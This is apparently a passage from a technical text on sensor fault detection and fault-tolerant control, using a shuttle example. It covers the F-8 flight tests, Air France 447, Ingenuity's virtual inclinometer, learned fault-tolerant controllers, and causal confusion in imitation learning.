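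A bank of observers solves the problem more directly by leaving a different sensor out of each observer. Suppose there are three sensors and three observers, and observer 2 doesn't use sensor 2. A fault in sensor 2 disturbs the residuals of observers 1 and 3 but leaves the residual of observer 2 near zero, which identifies the faulty sensor. Chen prefers this arrangement to one in which each residual responds to a single fault. That alternative could locate several simultaneous faults, but it normally leaves the designer no freedom to make the residuals less sensitive to model errors.

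The shuttle can use half of this scheme. Its position-based observer doesn't use the wheel-speed sensor, so its speed estimate is an independent check on that sensor. A wheel-speed bias of 1 m/s shifts the difference between the sensor reading and the estimate by 1 m/s for as long as the bias lasts, against noise of about 0.2 m/s. The parity relation between position and speed took 2 s to reveal the same bias, but the observer reveals it in a single reading because it already has a good speed estimate when the fault occurs. However, the observer also uses the commands, so every 1% of gradient adds an error of 0.1 m/s.

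An unknown-input observer removes errors of this kind. The designer adds to the model a disturbance d(k) of unknown size that enters in a known way:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + E d(k)

The aim is to choose the observer so that d cancels from the error equation. This requires at least as many independent measurements as unknown inputs, and the measurements must respond to them at the very next step. (In matrix terms, CE must have the same rank as E.) A gradient changes the shuttle's speed first and its position one step later. The position sensor alone therefore fails the test, but the wheel-speed sensor passes. The resulting observer uses the measured speed in place of the commands:

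p̂(k+1) = p̂(k) + 0.1 yᵥ(k) + l [yₚ(k) − p̂(k)]

Here l is a scalar gain. This equation has no acceleration term, so gradients and passenger loads don't affect its residual. Motor and brake faults don't affect it either, because they enter the plant in the same way as a gradient. Chen shows that, for the same reason, actuator faults can't always be isolated from one another, whereas a residual can always be made insensitive to a chosen sensor.

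Another approach is to run one filter for each hypothesis and compare how well they predict. Janakiraman, Schopferer and de Visser, in *Fault Detection and Estimation of Fault Redundant Airspeed using Unscented Kalman Filter*, did this for an aircraft's pitot tube, which measures airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. Insects, dirt or water can block the tube, and the reading rises as the aircraft climbs and falls as it descends, whatever the true airspeed. One filter assumes a healthy sensor, and the other has an extra state variable for the airspeed fault. The residuals of the two filters determine which hypothesis is more probable.

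Both filters predict the airspeed from accelerometers and gyroscopes, so they do not need an accurate aerodynamic model. In tests on a simulated Cessna Citation, the filter with the extra variable estimated the state without bias despite unknown disturbances. Real blockages may develop differently from simulated ones, and the method depends on working accelerometers and gyroscopes.

### When to raise the alarm

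Each of these methods produces a residual, which is treated as a sign of a fault if it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches smaller faults but causes more false alarms. Averaging over more readings reduces both false alarms and missed faults, but delays detection.

Deckert (1983), in *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis for the F-8 Digital*, gives a simple rule for a pair of identical sensors. The engineer picks a fault size F that the monitor must catch, averages the difference between the two sensors over N readings, and sets the threshold at three-quarters of F. This is halfway between F and F/2, a discrepancy too small to count as a fault. If each sensor has noise σ, the average has noise σ√(2/N). Deckert wanted an error probability of one in 10,000 and so made the remaining margin of F/4 equal to 3.65 standard deviations. Solving for N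 gives

N ≈ 426 (σ/F)²

For two wheel-speed sensors with noise of 0.1 m/s, detecting a fault of 1 m/s takes about 4 readings, or 0.4 s. A fault of 0.5 m/s takes 17 readings, and one of 0.25 m/s takes 68. Halving the size of the fault quadruples the delay, so the shuttle travels 17 m before a 0.5 m/s fault is detected and 68 m before a 0.25 m/s fault is.

A fixed window is wasteful when the first few readings already settle the matter. The sequential probability ratio test lets the evidence determine how long to wait. Deckert, Desai and colleagues (1978), in *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification for the NASA F-8 DFBW*, used it to choose between two hypotheses about a residual with noise σ: its average is μ if the sensor is faulty and zero if it is healthy. After n readings, the test computes

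Sₙ = Σ (μ/σ²)(μ/2 − r(k)), summed over the n readings

The sum is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the readings if the sensor is healthy divided by their probability if it is faulty. For positive μ, readings above μ/2 lower the sum and readings below μ/2 raise it. The test declares a fault if the sum falls to a lower threshold and clears the sensor if it rises to an upper one. While the sum is between the thresholds, the test takes another reading. For error probabilities of one in 10,000, the thresholds are −9.2 and +9.2.

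A sequential probability ratio test can check for a bias of 0.5 m/s in the difference between the shuttle's wheel speed and the observer's estimate, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. A faulty sensor lowers the summed log-likelihood ratio by 3.1 per reading on average, so the test needs about three readings to reach a decision. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs nine. If the noise is independent between readings, no test with these error rates needs fewer readings on average than the sequential test. However, the observer's errors persist for several steps, so the sum would overstate the evidence.

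A steady error in the model causes a worse problem. On a 3% downhill gradient, the observer's speed estimate settles 0.3 m/s too low. The residual of a healthy sensor then averages 0.3 m/s, which is above μ/2. The sum falls by 0.6 per reading, and after about 1.5 s the test raises a false alarm. Waiting longer makes this worse, because the steady error accumulates in proportion to n, while random noise does so only in proportion to √n.

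Deckert's modified test subtracts an allowance for such errors. For positive μ, it uses

Sₙ = Σ (μ/σ²)(μ/2 − r(k) + E(k))

where E(k) is the largest error that the engineer expects from a healthy sensor and an imperfect model at that moment. With E = 0.3 m/s, the shuttle's sensor keeps a clean record on the gradient. But the smallest bias that can trigger the alarm on level track rises from just over 0.25 m/s to just over 0.55 m/s, so the original target of 0.5 m/s is now out of reach. Choosing E too small leads to false accusations, and choosing it too large delays detection or prevents it.

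### The F-8 flight tests

NASA tried this test on its F-8 Digital Fly-by-Wire aircraft, a converted fighter whose computers carried the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Deckert and his colleagues at the Draper Laboratory wanted to use two sensors of each type instead of the usual three, and to settle disagreements between the two with data from the aircraft's other instruments.

The team knew about detection filters and banks of filters but chose not to use them, because it judged that they didn't account well enough for model errors and ordinary sensor errors, and that some were too complex for the flight computers. It made this judgement before the flights and did not base it on a comparison. The chosen algorithm monitored ten pairs of instruments every 0.06 s. It compared each pair directly and ran the sequential tests only after a disagreement, so the relations between different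 instruments had to be accurate for only a few seconds.

Those relations came from physics. For example, the change in an aircraft's attitude should match the sum of its measured rotation rates. The engineers listed the errors a healthy instrument might contribute, such as those from a slightly misaligned gyro, and added them to get E(k). Most of these errors grow during manoeuvres, so E(k) grew too. The algorithm could also label a sensor "conditionally failed" on weaker evidence. The control system would then use the other sensor while the test continued.

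The aircraft made seven flights from September 1979 to February 1980 and, after changes to the algorithm, six more from October 1980 to July 1981. The algorithm ran alongside the normal monitoring software and did not influence the controls. The pilot could add artificial faults from the cockpit to the readings the algorithm received. The table gives average times to identify the faulty sensor in steady flight, for biases 1.5 times the size the algorithm was meant to catch.

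| Sensor with the added bias | Time to identify it |
|---|---|
| Mach meter (speed relative to sound) | 0.06 s |
| Pitch attitude | 0.12 s |
| Lateral accelerometer | 0.30 s |
| Angle-of-attack vane | 0.54 s |
| Pitch rate gyro | 0.90 s |
| Normal accelerometer (across the wings' plane) | 6.51 s |
| Longitudinal accelerometer | 7.26 s |

The last two were slow because the algorithm compared them with changes in airspeed, which a gust can also cause, and the engineers had made a generous allowance for wind. Deckert thought a smaller allowance in calm air would speed up the test considerably. Until the algorithm identified the bad sensor, a control system using the algorithm would average the pair's readings, which halves the error.

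Some faults showed up only during manoeuvres. In one case the pitch rate gyro read half the true value, which makes no difference when the aircraft isn't pitching. The algorithm detected the disagreement during one manoeuvre, but the pitch rate died away before it could identify the faulty gyro. It then reset its test and identified the gyro during the next manoeuvre in 18 samples, or about 1.1 s.

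The strongest evidence comes from an unplanned fault. During an early flight, at 12 km and just above the speed of sound, an electrical component failed in one of the two angle-of-attack vanes. The algorithm identified the faulty vane 24 s before the aircraft's normal software detected a fault. That software could not have determined by itself which vane of a pair was faulty. On another occasion, a flight computer failed and all the readings it handled jumped to their negative limits. The algorithm provisionally rejected them at once and confirmed every one as faulty within 1.3 s.

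The algorithm had one serious difficulty in the last three flights. In tight turns, it struggled to identify a positive bias in a normal accelerometer. After long analysis, the engineers traced the problem to the two Mach meters, which both read 0.05 too low because they drew air pressure from the same openings. This error was as large as the smallest Mach fault the algorithm was meant to catch, but the paired comparison could not detect it because the meters agreed with each other. When the engineers removed the error from the recorded data, the accelerometer test worked well.

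Deckert and colleagues had foreseen this type of fault in 1978. Their earlier design started the cross-checks at regular intervals, even when the two sensors agreed, to find errors common to both. The flight version started them only after a disagreement. Periodic checks would have taken more computing time and required the physical relations to hold more often, but they can detect shared errors that comparing identical sensors cannot reveal.

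Deckert concluded from these flights that interpreting slow errors in the residual had mattered much more than having an optimal decision rule. The engineer has to decide whether a slow change is a sensor fault or an ordinary imperfection in the model. The sequential test adds up evidence efficiently, but it can't distinguish the two, as the shuttle on its gradient shows. The F-8 had similar trouble with altimeters that lagged behind the true altitude and stuck by 10 to 30 m, and with attitude gyros so inaccurate in steep banks that the engineers replaced them.

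The allowance worked well when the team deliberately put errors into the model. When the wings' lift coefficient was wrong by 10%, the algorithm sometimes could not identify the faulty angle-of-attack vane, but the engineers never saw it identify the healthy one as faulty, which would have been worse. Deckert acknowledged that nine hours of flying were too few to measure rates of false or missed alarms. The tuning had also taken so much tedious analysis of recorded flights that Deckert considered it impractical to repeat for every aircraft in a fleet.

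### Learning residuals from data

Fitting the relations automatically would remove much of that work, and engineers have tried this for decades. Van Schalkwyk (1991), in *Control System Failure Monitoring Using Generalized Parity Relations*, tested the idea on the Mini-Mast, an experimental space structure at NASA's Langley centre. Van Schalkwyk derived parity relations from a model of the structure, also estimated them directly from recorded commands and readings, and then simulated faults in the recordings. The method worked for every type of component in the study.

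A neural network such as Diag2Diag, from the fusion study, extends the method to nonlinear relations. On the F-8, a network might have predicted lift better at high angles of attack, where the engineers' formulas were least accurate. The allowance E could then have been smaller, and the vane test could have been conclusive more often.

But a learned residual still depends on an accurate model, and the network serving as that model depends on the recordings used to train it. If the engineers had trained a network on early F-8 flights, when both Mach meters read 0.05 low, it would have learned that error as normal behaviour. Its residual would have stayed small until someone repaired the meters, and then the correct readings would have looked faulty.

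The allowance for model error is also harder to justify for a network. An engineer can bound the effect of a misaligned gyro from its geometry, even in a manoeuvre that nobody has flown, but a network's error on held-out recordings is weak evidence of its error in manoeuvres that no recording includes. Training also cannot make a weakly detectable fault strongly detectable, because once the residual has faded, the readings are the same as a healthy plant's.

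Learning therefore seems most useful for the parts of a model that engineers know only from experiment, such as lift coefficients.

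## Reconfiguring a controller after a fault

After a monitor identifies a faulty sensor, the controller has to run the plant without that sensor. Engineers prepare for this in two ways. Passive fault tolerance uses one fixed controller designed to cope with every fault on a predefined list. Active fault tolerance detects the fault and then changes the controller.

A passive controller needs no diagnosis and reacts at once. But it must keep the plant stable under all the listed faults, which makes it conservative, and Jiang points out that its behavior under an unlisted fault is unpredictable. According to *A Survey on Active Fault-Tolerant Control Systems*, it may also respond more slowly when there is no fault. An active system can adapt its response to the fault if the diagnosis is correct and arrives in time. In an example Jiang gives, the pilot of an American Airlines DC-10 that crashed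 in May 1979 had about 15 s to react.

After a fault, a designer can change a controller's parameters, structure, or goal. Adjusting a parameter, such as a gain, keeps the same sensors and actuators, while changing the structure connects the controller to different ones. Changing the goal might mean lowering the target speed. A lost sensor usually calls for a change of structure, because adjusting a gain can't restore the missing reading. Engineers can store a controller for each fault in advance or have the computer design a new one when a fault occurs. Jiang notes that stored controllers cover fewer kinds of fault, while a computer designing a new one has to finish while the fault is still developing.

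### Hiding the fault from the controller

Redesigning a whole controller is a lot of work, and the original may be well tested. A common alternative is to keep the original controller and put software between it and the faulty plant. When a sensor is lost, this software is a virtual sensor, which replaces the missing measurement with an estimate.

The observer of the previous section can do this job. Let C₁ be the matrix C with the lost sensor's row set to zero, and let y(k) contain a zero in place of the lost reading. The virtual sensor is then

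x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L [y(k) − C₁ x̂(k)]

ŷ(k) = y(k) + (C − C₁) x̂(k)

The first line estimates the state from the remaining sensors. The second passes their readings on unchanged and fills the gap from the estimate, so the controller receives a complete list ŷ(k). If e = x − x̂ is the estimation error, and leaving noise aside,

ŷ(k) = C x(k) − (C − C₁) e(k)

e(k+1) = (A − LC₁) e(k)

As the error e decays to zero, ŷ approaches the readings of a healthy plant. The command doesn't affect e, so the controller can't make the estimate worse. Therefore, if the linear model is exact and the remaining sensors determine the whole state, a controller that was stable with the real sensor is also stable with the virtual one.

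A virtual actuator does the same for a weak or broken actuator. *Active Fault Tolerant Control of Grid-Connected DER* (2018), which applies the method to small generators on a power grid, explains that designing a virtual actuator requires a model of the plant but no knowledge of the controller. The virtual actuator converts the controller's commands into ones that the remaining actuators can carry out. It also simulates the difference between the healthy plant and the faulty one, and adds it to the measurements.

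The block can hide too much of a fault from the controller. If a shuttle's brakes lose half their force, the block doubles each braking command and the shuttle stops normally. But if a command of −2 m/s² already required the brakes' full force, doubling it has no effect, and the shuttle slows at only 1 m/s². A healthy shuttle braking from 10 m/s would stop after 5 s and 25 m, so the controller then receives a speed of zero. The real shuttle is still moving at 5 m/s and will take 50 m in total to stop. Something outside the controller has to lower the requested speed to about 7 m/s, from which the weakened brakes can stop the shuttle in 25 m.

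### The shuttle without its wheel-speed sensor

If the shuttle loses its wheel-speed sensor, the simplest virtual sensor divides the distance covered in a window of T seconds by T:

v̂(t) = [yₚ(t) − yₚ(t−T)] / T

The difference between two position readings has noise of 0.42 m, so a speed estimated over a window of T seconds has noise of 0.42/T m/s. That is 4.2 m/s for a 0.1 s window, nearly half the cruising speed, and 0.42 m/s for a 1 s window.

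The longer window makes the estimate late. It is the average speed over the window, which describes the shuttle as it was about T/2 earlier. Suppose the controller commands an acceleration of −K times the estimated speed error, and let v now stand for the true deviation from 10 m/s. In continuous time and without noise, the loop is

v′(t) = −K × (average of v over the last T seconds)

With an instant measurement, any positive K would be stable. With the window, a high K makes the controller go on correcting an error that has already gone, and the speed starts to oscillate. At the limit of stability, the oscillation has a period of 2T. Averaging such a wave over half its period delays it by a quarter of a period and reduces its height to 2/π of the original. The two sides of the equation then balance if π/T = 2K/π, so stability requires

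K < π²/(2T)

This limit is about 49 per second for T = 0.1 s and 4.9 per second for T = 1 s. The shuttle's controller acts only once every 0.1 s, which lowers the limits further, to about 10 and 3.5 per second.

In practice, noise limits the gain well before stability does, because the controller multiplies the noise by K and sends it to the motor and brakes. The table shows the gain at which noise moves the command by 0.1 m/s², and how long the shuttle takes to correct most of a speed error at that gain.

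| Source of the speed | Noise | Gain K | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel-speed sensor | 0.1 m/s | 1 per second | 1 s |
| Position, window of 0.1 s | 4.2 m/s | 0.024 per second | 42 s |
| Position, window of 1 s | 0.42 m/s | 0.24 per second | 4 s |
| Observer with L = (0.4, 0.4) | 0.16 m/s | 0.6 per second | 1.6 s |

The controller must respond more slowly after the fault, whichever substitute it uses. A passive design would ignore the wheel-speed sensor from the start and so always have the 4 s response, while an active design would keep the 1 s response until the sensor failed.

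The observer does best in the table because it also uses the commands, but its error on hills now affects the shuttle's actual speed. On a 3% downhill gradient, a controller that holds the estimated speed at 10 m/s runs the shuttle at 10.3 m/s.

### How long a substitute must stay accurate

Such errors matter more in a replacement than in a monitor. Deckert considered a simpler scheme for the F-8, in which the computer would discard both sensors of a type as soon as they disagreed and fly on a synthesised value. Deckert preferred to find the faulty sensor and keep the good one, for two reasons. First, a synthesised value used for isolation has to be accurate only for the seconds between detecting the disagreement and resolving it, whereas a replacement has to stay accurate for the rest of the mission. Second, the isolation test allows for model errors, which is much harder to do in a control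 law. A control law has to act on each value as it arrives and can't wait for more evidence, as the test can.

The shuttle's relation between position and speed illustrates the first reason. Over the 2 s window used to detect a faulty sensor, a wheel worn by 1% adds an error of only 0.2 m. If the position sensor failed and the controller computed position by integrating wheel speed, the same wear would add 6 m of error every minute, and the shuttle would soon miss its platforms.

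Computing speed from recent positions works better than computing position from speed, because the result is noisy and delayed but doesn't get worse with time. Deckert's argument is therefore strongest for estimates that accumulate error. A replacement estimate may be good enough if its error stays bounded, or if the controller needs it only briefly.

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter on Mars met both conditions. In 2022, its inclinometer stopped working as winter nights cooled the helicopter to about −80 °C. NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction*, by the helicopter's chief pilot Håvard Grip, explains that this sensor measured the direction of gravity before take-off to give the navigation software the helicopter's tilt. The software didn't use the sensor in flight but needed it to start properly.

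Ingenuity also carried an inertial measurement unit, whose accelerometers can sense gravity while the helicopter stands still. They are somewhat less accurate than the inclinometer for this purpose, but the team judged them good enough for a safe take-off. Before the helicopter reached Mars, engineers had written a software patch that intercepted the inclinometer's useless data packets and inserted packets in the same format, built from the unit's accelerometer readings. The patch created a virtual sensor in the strict sense, because the navigation algorithms ran unchanged. Space Explored's *Ingenuity makes flight 29 after fixing a dead sensor* (2022) reports that the next flight lasted over a minute and covered 179 m.

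The case supports Deckert's distinction, but it was an easy case. The helicopter was on the ground, people diagnosed the fault, and they had days to install the change. The substitute measured the same quantity as the lost sensor and had to be accurate only until take-off. The substitution also reduced redundancy, since an error in the inertial unit would now affect the starting tilt as well as the flight.

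### Switching at the wrong moment

A controller that switches while the plant is moving has less margin for error, and even a correct switch can cause a jolt. Suppose the shuttle's wheel-speed sensor has been reading 1 m/s too high, so the controller has slowed the shuttle to 9 m/s. When the virtual sensor takes over, the speed supplied to the controller drops from 10 to 9 m/s. With a gain of 1 per second, the commanded acceleration jumps by 1 m/s², enough for standing passengers to notice. Blending the two readings over a second or two softens the jolt but keeps the faulty reading in use after the monitor has detected the fault.

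Reconfiguration can introduce a new error if the diagnosis is wrong. *Fault-tolerant control under controller-driven sampling using virtual actuator strategy* (2013) shows that the controller behaves as if connected to a healthy plant if the diagnosis is correct. Suppose a shuttle is meant to travel at 10 m/s, its position reading slips backwards by 1 m every second, and the monitor wrongly attributes the fault to the wheel-speed sensor. The software then discards the correct speed and computes one from the position readings that is 1 m/s too low, so the controller accelerates the shuttle to 11 m/s.

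Each false alarm does less harm, but false alarms and intermittent faults can recur. Every switch between controllers disturbs the plant. If the next switch comes before the disturbance dies away, the disturbances can build up, even when each controller is stable on its own. Designers therefore set a minimum time between switches, called the dwell time. The 2020 survey describes a method by Allerhand and Shaked that accounts for dwell time and guarantees stability.

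A dwell time also delays the response to a second fault. If the shuttle had to wait 5 s between switches and its position sensor failed 1 s after the first switch, it would travel 40 m using readings from the failed sensor. One way to avoid this delay is to allow a switch to a more cautious controller at any time and apply the dwell time only to returning to normal.

Hybrid designs similarly use a passive controller to keep the plant stable while the diagnosis is uncertain, and an active part to improve performance later. Jiang calls this "buying time" and cites a design in which the loop stays stable whether or not the diagnosis is correct, so a wrong decision only reduces performance. On the shuttle, any disagreement between the sensors could immediately lower the gain and the target speed, before the monitor identifies the faulty sensor.

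### Air France 447

The flight controls of Airbus airliners degrade in planned steps. On the A330, computers use rules called control laws to convert the pilots' sidestick movements into positions of the control surfaces. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes the laws in the table. The load factor is the lift divided by the aircraft's weight.

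| Control law | Forward and back | Left and right | Near a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Stick sets the load factor | Stick sets the roll rate | Computers prevent a stall |
| Alternate 1 | Stick sets the load factor | Stick sets the roll rate | Warning only |
| Alternate 2 | Stick sets the load factor | Stick moves the surfaces directly | Warning only |
| Direct | Stick moves the surfaces directly | Stick moves the surfaces directly | Warning only |

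The aircraft has three airspeed measurements, and the flight-control computers normally use the middle one. If one differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the computers reject both and change to alternate 2. They also change to alternate 2 if the airspeed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second. This check can catch a fault shared by all three sensors.

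Air France Flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, had such a fault on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, and the error affected the airspeed and other values calculated from the same pressure readings. In BEA's worked example, ice that reduces the indicated airspeed from 272 to 97 knots also lowers the indicated altitude by about 300 ft and makes a 30-knot headwind appear to be a 249-knot tailwind.

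The autopilot disconnected and the controls changed to alternate 2 law. The two copilots now had to work out what had happened while managing the thrust and flying by hand at high altitude, without the normal-law protection that prevents a stall even with the stick held fully back. The monitoring that triggered the change is designed to respond to events like the icing of several probes, but the crew received no message that the airspeed was unreliable. The display showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thought might have led pilots to fear flying too fast.

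The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The sustained stall warning began 46 s after the autopilot disconnected. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of those seconds, and BEA could not rule out that the crew never recognised the stall warning. The pilot also may not have fully understood that the stall protection was no longer active. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

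Two further configuration changes made matters worse. The flight director, which shows the pilot what pitch to fly, had disappeared with the airspeed and came back automatically when two speeds agreed again. It returned four seconds before the stall warning with a target climb of 1,400 ft per minute, and BEA considers it likely that the pilot tried to follow it. Meanwhile, the other copilot switched the pilot's display to a different source of air data. The original source was about to recover, so the switch left the display without a valid speed for longer.

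The stall warning depended on the missing airspeed signal. When all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the software treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silences the warning, mainly to avoid false alarms when there is too little airflow. So in a deep stall, the warning can stop when the danger is greatest and start again when the pilot lowers the nose and the airspeed rises.

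BEA attributes the accident to a chain of events that includes the crew's inappropriate control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall. The decision to stop using the airspeed was sound, since a protection acting on false data can endanger an aircraft, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. The weakness was that the reconfiguration left two surprised pilots to diagnose the problem and apply a procedure that no message named. Blockages of this kind usually clear within a minute or two, so an automatic mode that held a safe pitch and thrust might have been enough until the airspeed readings recovered.

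### Controllers that learn to reconfigure

Dally's *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (2021) describes two ways for a learned controller to tolerate faults. It can keep learning in flight and adapt to the damaged aircraft, or it can be trained thoroughly enough beforehand that a fixed policy can still handle faults. These correspond roughly to active and passive fault tolerance.

An influential example of adaptation in flight is Neural-Fly for Fault Tolerance, which O'Connell, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-based Minimally-Sensed Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Flight Control*, tested on a 9.4 kg drone with eight motors. The method gives each motor i an effectiveness ηᵢ between 0 (dead) and 1 (healthy), and has no sensor that reports whether a motor is turning. It compares the forces on the drone with those that the motor commands should produce, and chooses the values that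 minimise

(squared prediction errors, with recent ones counting most) + γ Σ |ηᵢ − 1|

The second term penalises every departure from full health, so the method tends to attribute a disturbance to one dead motor rather than to eight slightly weak ones. An optimiser then redistributes the commands among the working motors, up to ten times a second. The software keeps sending the suspect motor its usual commands, because an idle motor would provide no further evidence about its condition.

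The neural network accounts for the aerodynamics. Without it, the motor estimates were reasonable in a hover but became unreliable in forward flight, when drag looked like a motor fault. The network's training data was ten minutes of manual flying that included no motor failures.

In flights at 7.5 m/s, the researchers switched off an outer motor. The method identified the failed motor and settled on a new distribution of commands in 0.66 s, and the average position error was 48% lower than with the drone's standard controller. With the network alone, without the fault estimate, the error was 74% higher than with the standard controller. An adaptive model that treats the effects of a dead motor as wind can therefore perform worse than no adaptation.

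The team also flew a controller that received a direct signal when the motor failed. Its position error was about the same, but its peak error in yaw (the direction the drone faces) averaged 1.9°, compared with 7.0° for the method without that signal and 12.9° for the standard controller. Each average covers four failures. In Caltech's *Virtual Sensors Help Aerial Vehicles Stay Aloft When Rotors Fail*, Soon-Jo Chung, one of the researchers, says the method provides essentially free virtual sensors, but a real sensor would have removed most of the remaining yaw error.

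Later work has extended both approaches. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of controllers that learn during flight, using an aircraft in the class covered by Europe's rules for large aeroplanes. *Transformer-Based Fault-Tolerant Control for Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Giral, Gómez and colleagues, 2024) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to convert the desired altitude, heading and airspeed directly into control commands for damaged drones.

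Many designs still rely on a separate diagnosis of the fault. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the policy receives a description of which control surfaces are stuck and at what angle. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) found some spacecraft policies that get such information from observers or learned estimators, and others that adapt without a fault estimate.

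*Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, 2026) compares policies that control a simulated robot with and without information about its thruster faults. The robot floats on a flat surface, has eight thrusters and a reaction wheel, and must reach a point and stay within 5 cm of it. With four faulty thrusters, the paper's policy succeeded in 70.2% of trials without any information about the faults. A policy that received the exact condition of every thruster succeeded in 82.4%, and one trained without faults succeeded in 4.8%. The difference between the informed and uninformed policies depended on the type of fault.

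| Fault in four thrusters | Success without fault information | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced thrust | 96.2% | 98.8% |
| Stuck open | 72.7% | 84.8% |
| Dead | 52.2% | 80.1% |

The policy has a memory, so it could in principle work out from recent motion which thrusters had failed. However, a version without memory, which can't diagnose faults from past motion, still succeeded in 66.4% of trials. Most of the tolerance therefore seems to come from a way of moving that works under many different faults. This is closer to passive fault tolerance than the word "adaptation" in the paper's title suggests. When the faults appeared partway through a trial, the two versions' success rates fell by almost the same amount, to 64.7% and 61.0%.

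In the drone and floating-robot experiments, actuators failed but the navigation sensors kept working. This makes the problem easier, because the sensors still measure how the damaged plant moves. Neural-Fly for Fault Tolerance infers a dead motor from a gap between expected and measured acceleration. A faulty accelerometer could produce the same gap, and the method might then reduce its use of a healthy motor. *Adaptive UAV Control with Sensor and Actuator Faults Recovery* (2025) addresses both kinds of fault in fixed-wing drones, including in icing conditions. Atmaca, de Visser and van Kampen treat simultaneous faults in an aircraft's actuators and inertial sensors, so far in simulation. They use a Kalman filter to identify the sensor faults and a separate algorithm to update the aircraft model.

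## How a learned policy comes to depend on a signal

An engineer who expects a sensor to fail can prepare a virtual sensor or a second control law. Ordinary training provides no such backup, because it only adjusts a network's weights to raise the reward or match an expert's actions more closely on the training data. If every sensor works in those data, the network comes to rely mostly on the input that best predicts good actions and very little on a noisier input that carries the same information.

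Suppose the shuttle's policy works out its speed from two sources. The wheel-speed sensor has noise of 0.1 m/s, and the distance covered in the last second gives the speed with noise of 0.42 m/s. At steady speed, the most accurate weighted average gives each source a weight in proportion to one over its variance, so the share for the wheel-speed sensor is

(1/0.1²) / (1/0.1² + 1/0.42²) = 100 / 105.7 ≈ 0.95

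Adding the position readings to the wheel-speed sensor reduces the noise in the speed estimate from 0.100 m/s to 0.097 m/s. This is a reduction of only 3%, so a policy that did not use the position readings would score almost as well in training.

Suppose the wheel-speed sensor fails while the shuttle is traveling at 10 m/s, and the software replaces the missing reading with zero. The policy's speed estimate drops to 0.054 × 10, or about 0.54 m/s, so the policy accelerates as hard as the motor allows. This barely reduces the error, because the estimate rises by only 0.054 m/s for every 1 m/s of real speed. The estimate would not reach the 10 m/s target until the shuttle was traveling at about 186 m/s. The position readings alone were good enough to run the shuttle, as long as the controller responded more slowly.

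A network could learn a better rule, such as ignoring the wheel speed whenever the two sources disagree badly. But healthy sources almost never differ by more than 1.5 m/s, so the training data contain no case of a 10 m/s difference, and nothing in training determines what the network does there. Modality dropout, which hides whole sensors at random during training, supplies such cases. An engineer can read the 95% directly from the gains of a hand-built estimator, but has to measure a network's dependence on each sensor by switching the sensors off one at a time.

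### Copying the wrong cue

A policy, especially one that learns by imitation, can also come to depend on something that, unlike wheel speed, has no bearing on the right action. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a network learns to predict an expert's action from the current observations.

Suppose a network learns to drive the shuttle from recordings of a human driver, and its inputs are the position, the speed and the previous command. A run between two stations takes 60 s, or 600 steps, and the driver changes the command four times, to accelerate, cruise, brake and finally release the brakes. The rule "repeat the previous command" therefore matches the driver's command on 596 of the 600 steps. That is excellent accuracy by the standards of supervised learning, but a shuttle that follows the rule never leaves the first station.

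Without the previous command among its inputs, the network would have had to use the position and speed, and would probably have driven better. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) drew attention to this effect, in which more information makes the imitator worse, in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They demonstrated it in several benchmark control tasks and in realistic driving settings. Their explanation was that cloning ignores what causes the expert's actions. On the expert's data, a correlate of the action works just as well as a cause, and the difference shows only when the imitator takes over and its own actions start to determine what it observes.

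The problem has several names. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists the inertia problem, in which a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and the copycat problem, in which a policy with access to past observations learns to repeat its last action. Some researchers reject the causal explanation and blame covariate shift, in which the imitator's mistakes lead it into situations missing from its training data. The disagreement matters less in practice, since both sides predict that a good score on recorded data is weak evidence of good driving. More data of the same kind may not help, because copying an input can be the exact solution of the imitation problem, as in a case that *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes.

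The misleading cue can also be an object in the scene rather than a past action. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a person teaches a robot to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, and it will grasp the cup correctly until somebody moves the bowl. This kind of dependence is awkward for fault-tolerant control because engineers can list and monitor the shuttle's sensors but would not think to monitor the bowl.

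Larger models also have this problem, including vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested several of these models on packing a meal. They skipped the burger, which should have gone in first, and went straight to the fries, even though they could make the necessary movements and had clear instructions. The paper attributes this to the models having turned a regular but non-causal pattern in their training data into a rigid rule.

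### Remedies for causal confusion

De Haan and colleagues proposed intervention as a remedy, because passive recordings can't separate a cause from a correlate. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes their method in two stages. The first trains policies for many guesses about which inputs matter. The second uses targeted experiments to find the right guess, either by running the policies or by asking the expert. The shuttle has three inputs, so there are only eight possible sets of inputs to consider. A trial run from a standstill would quickly eliminate the set that contains just the previous command.

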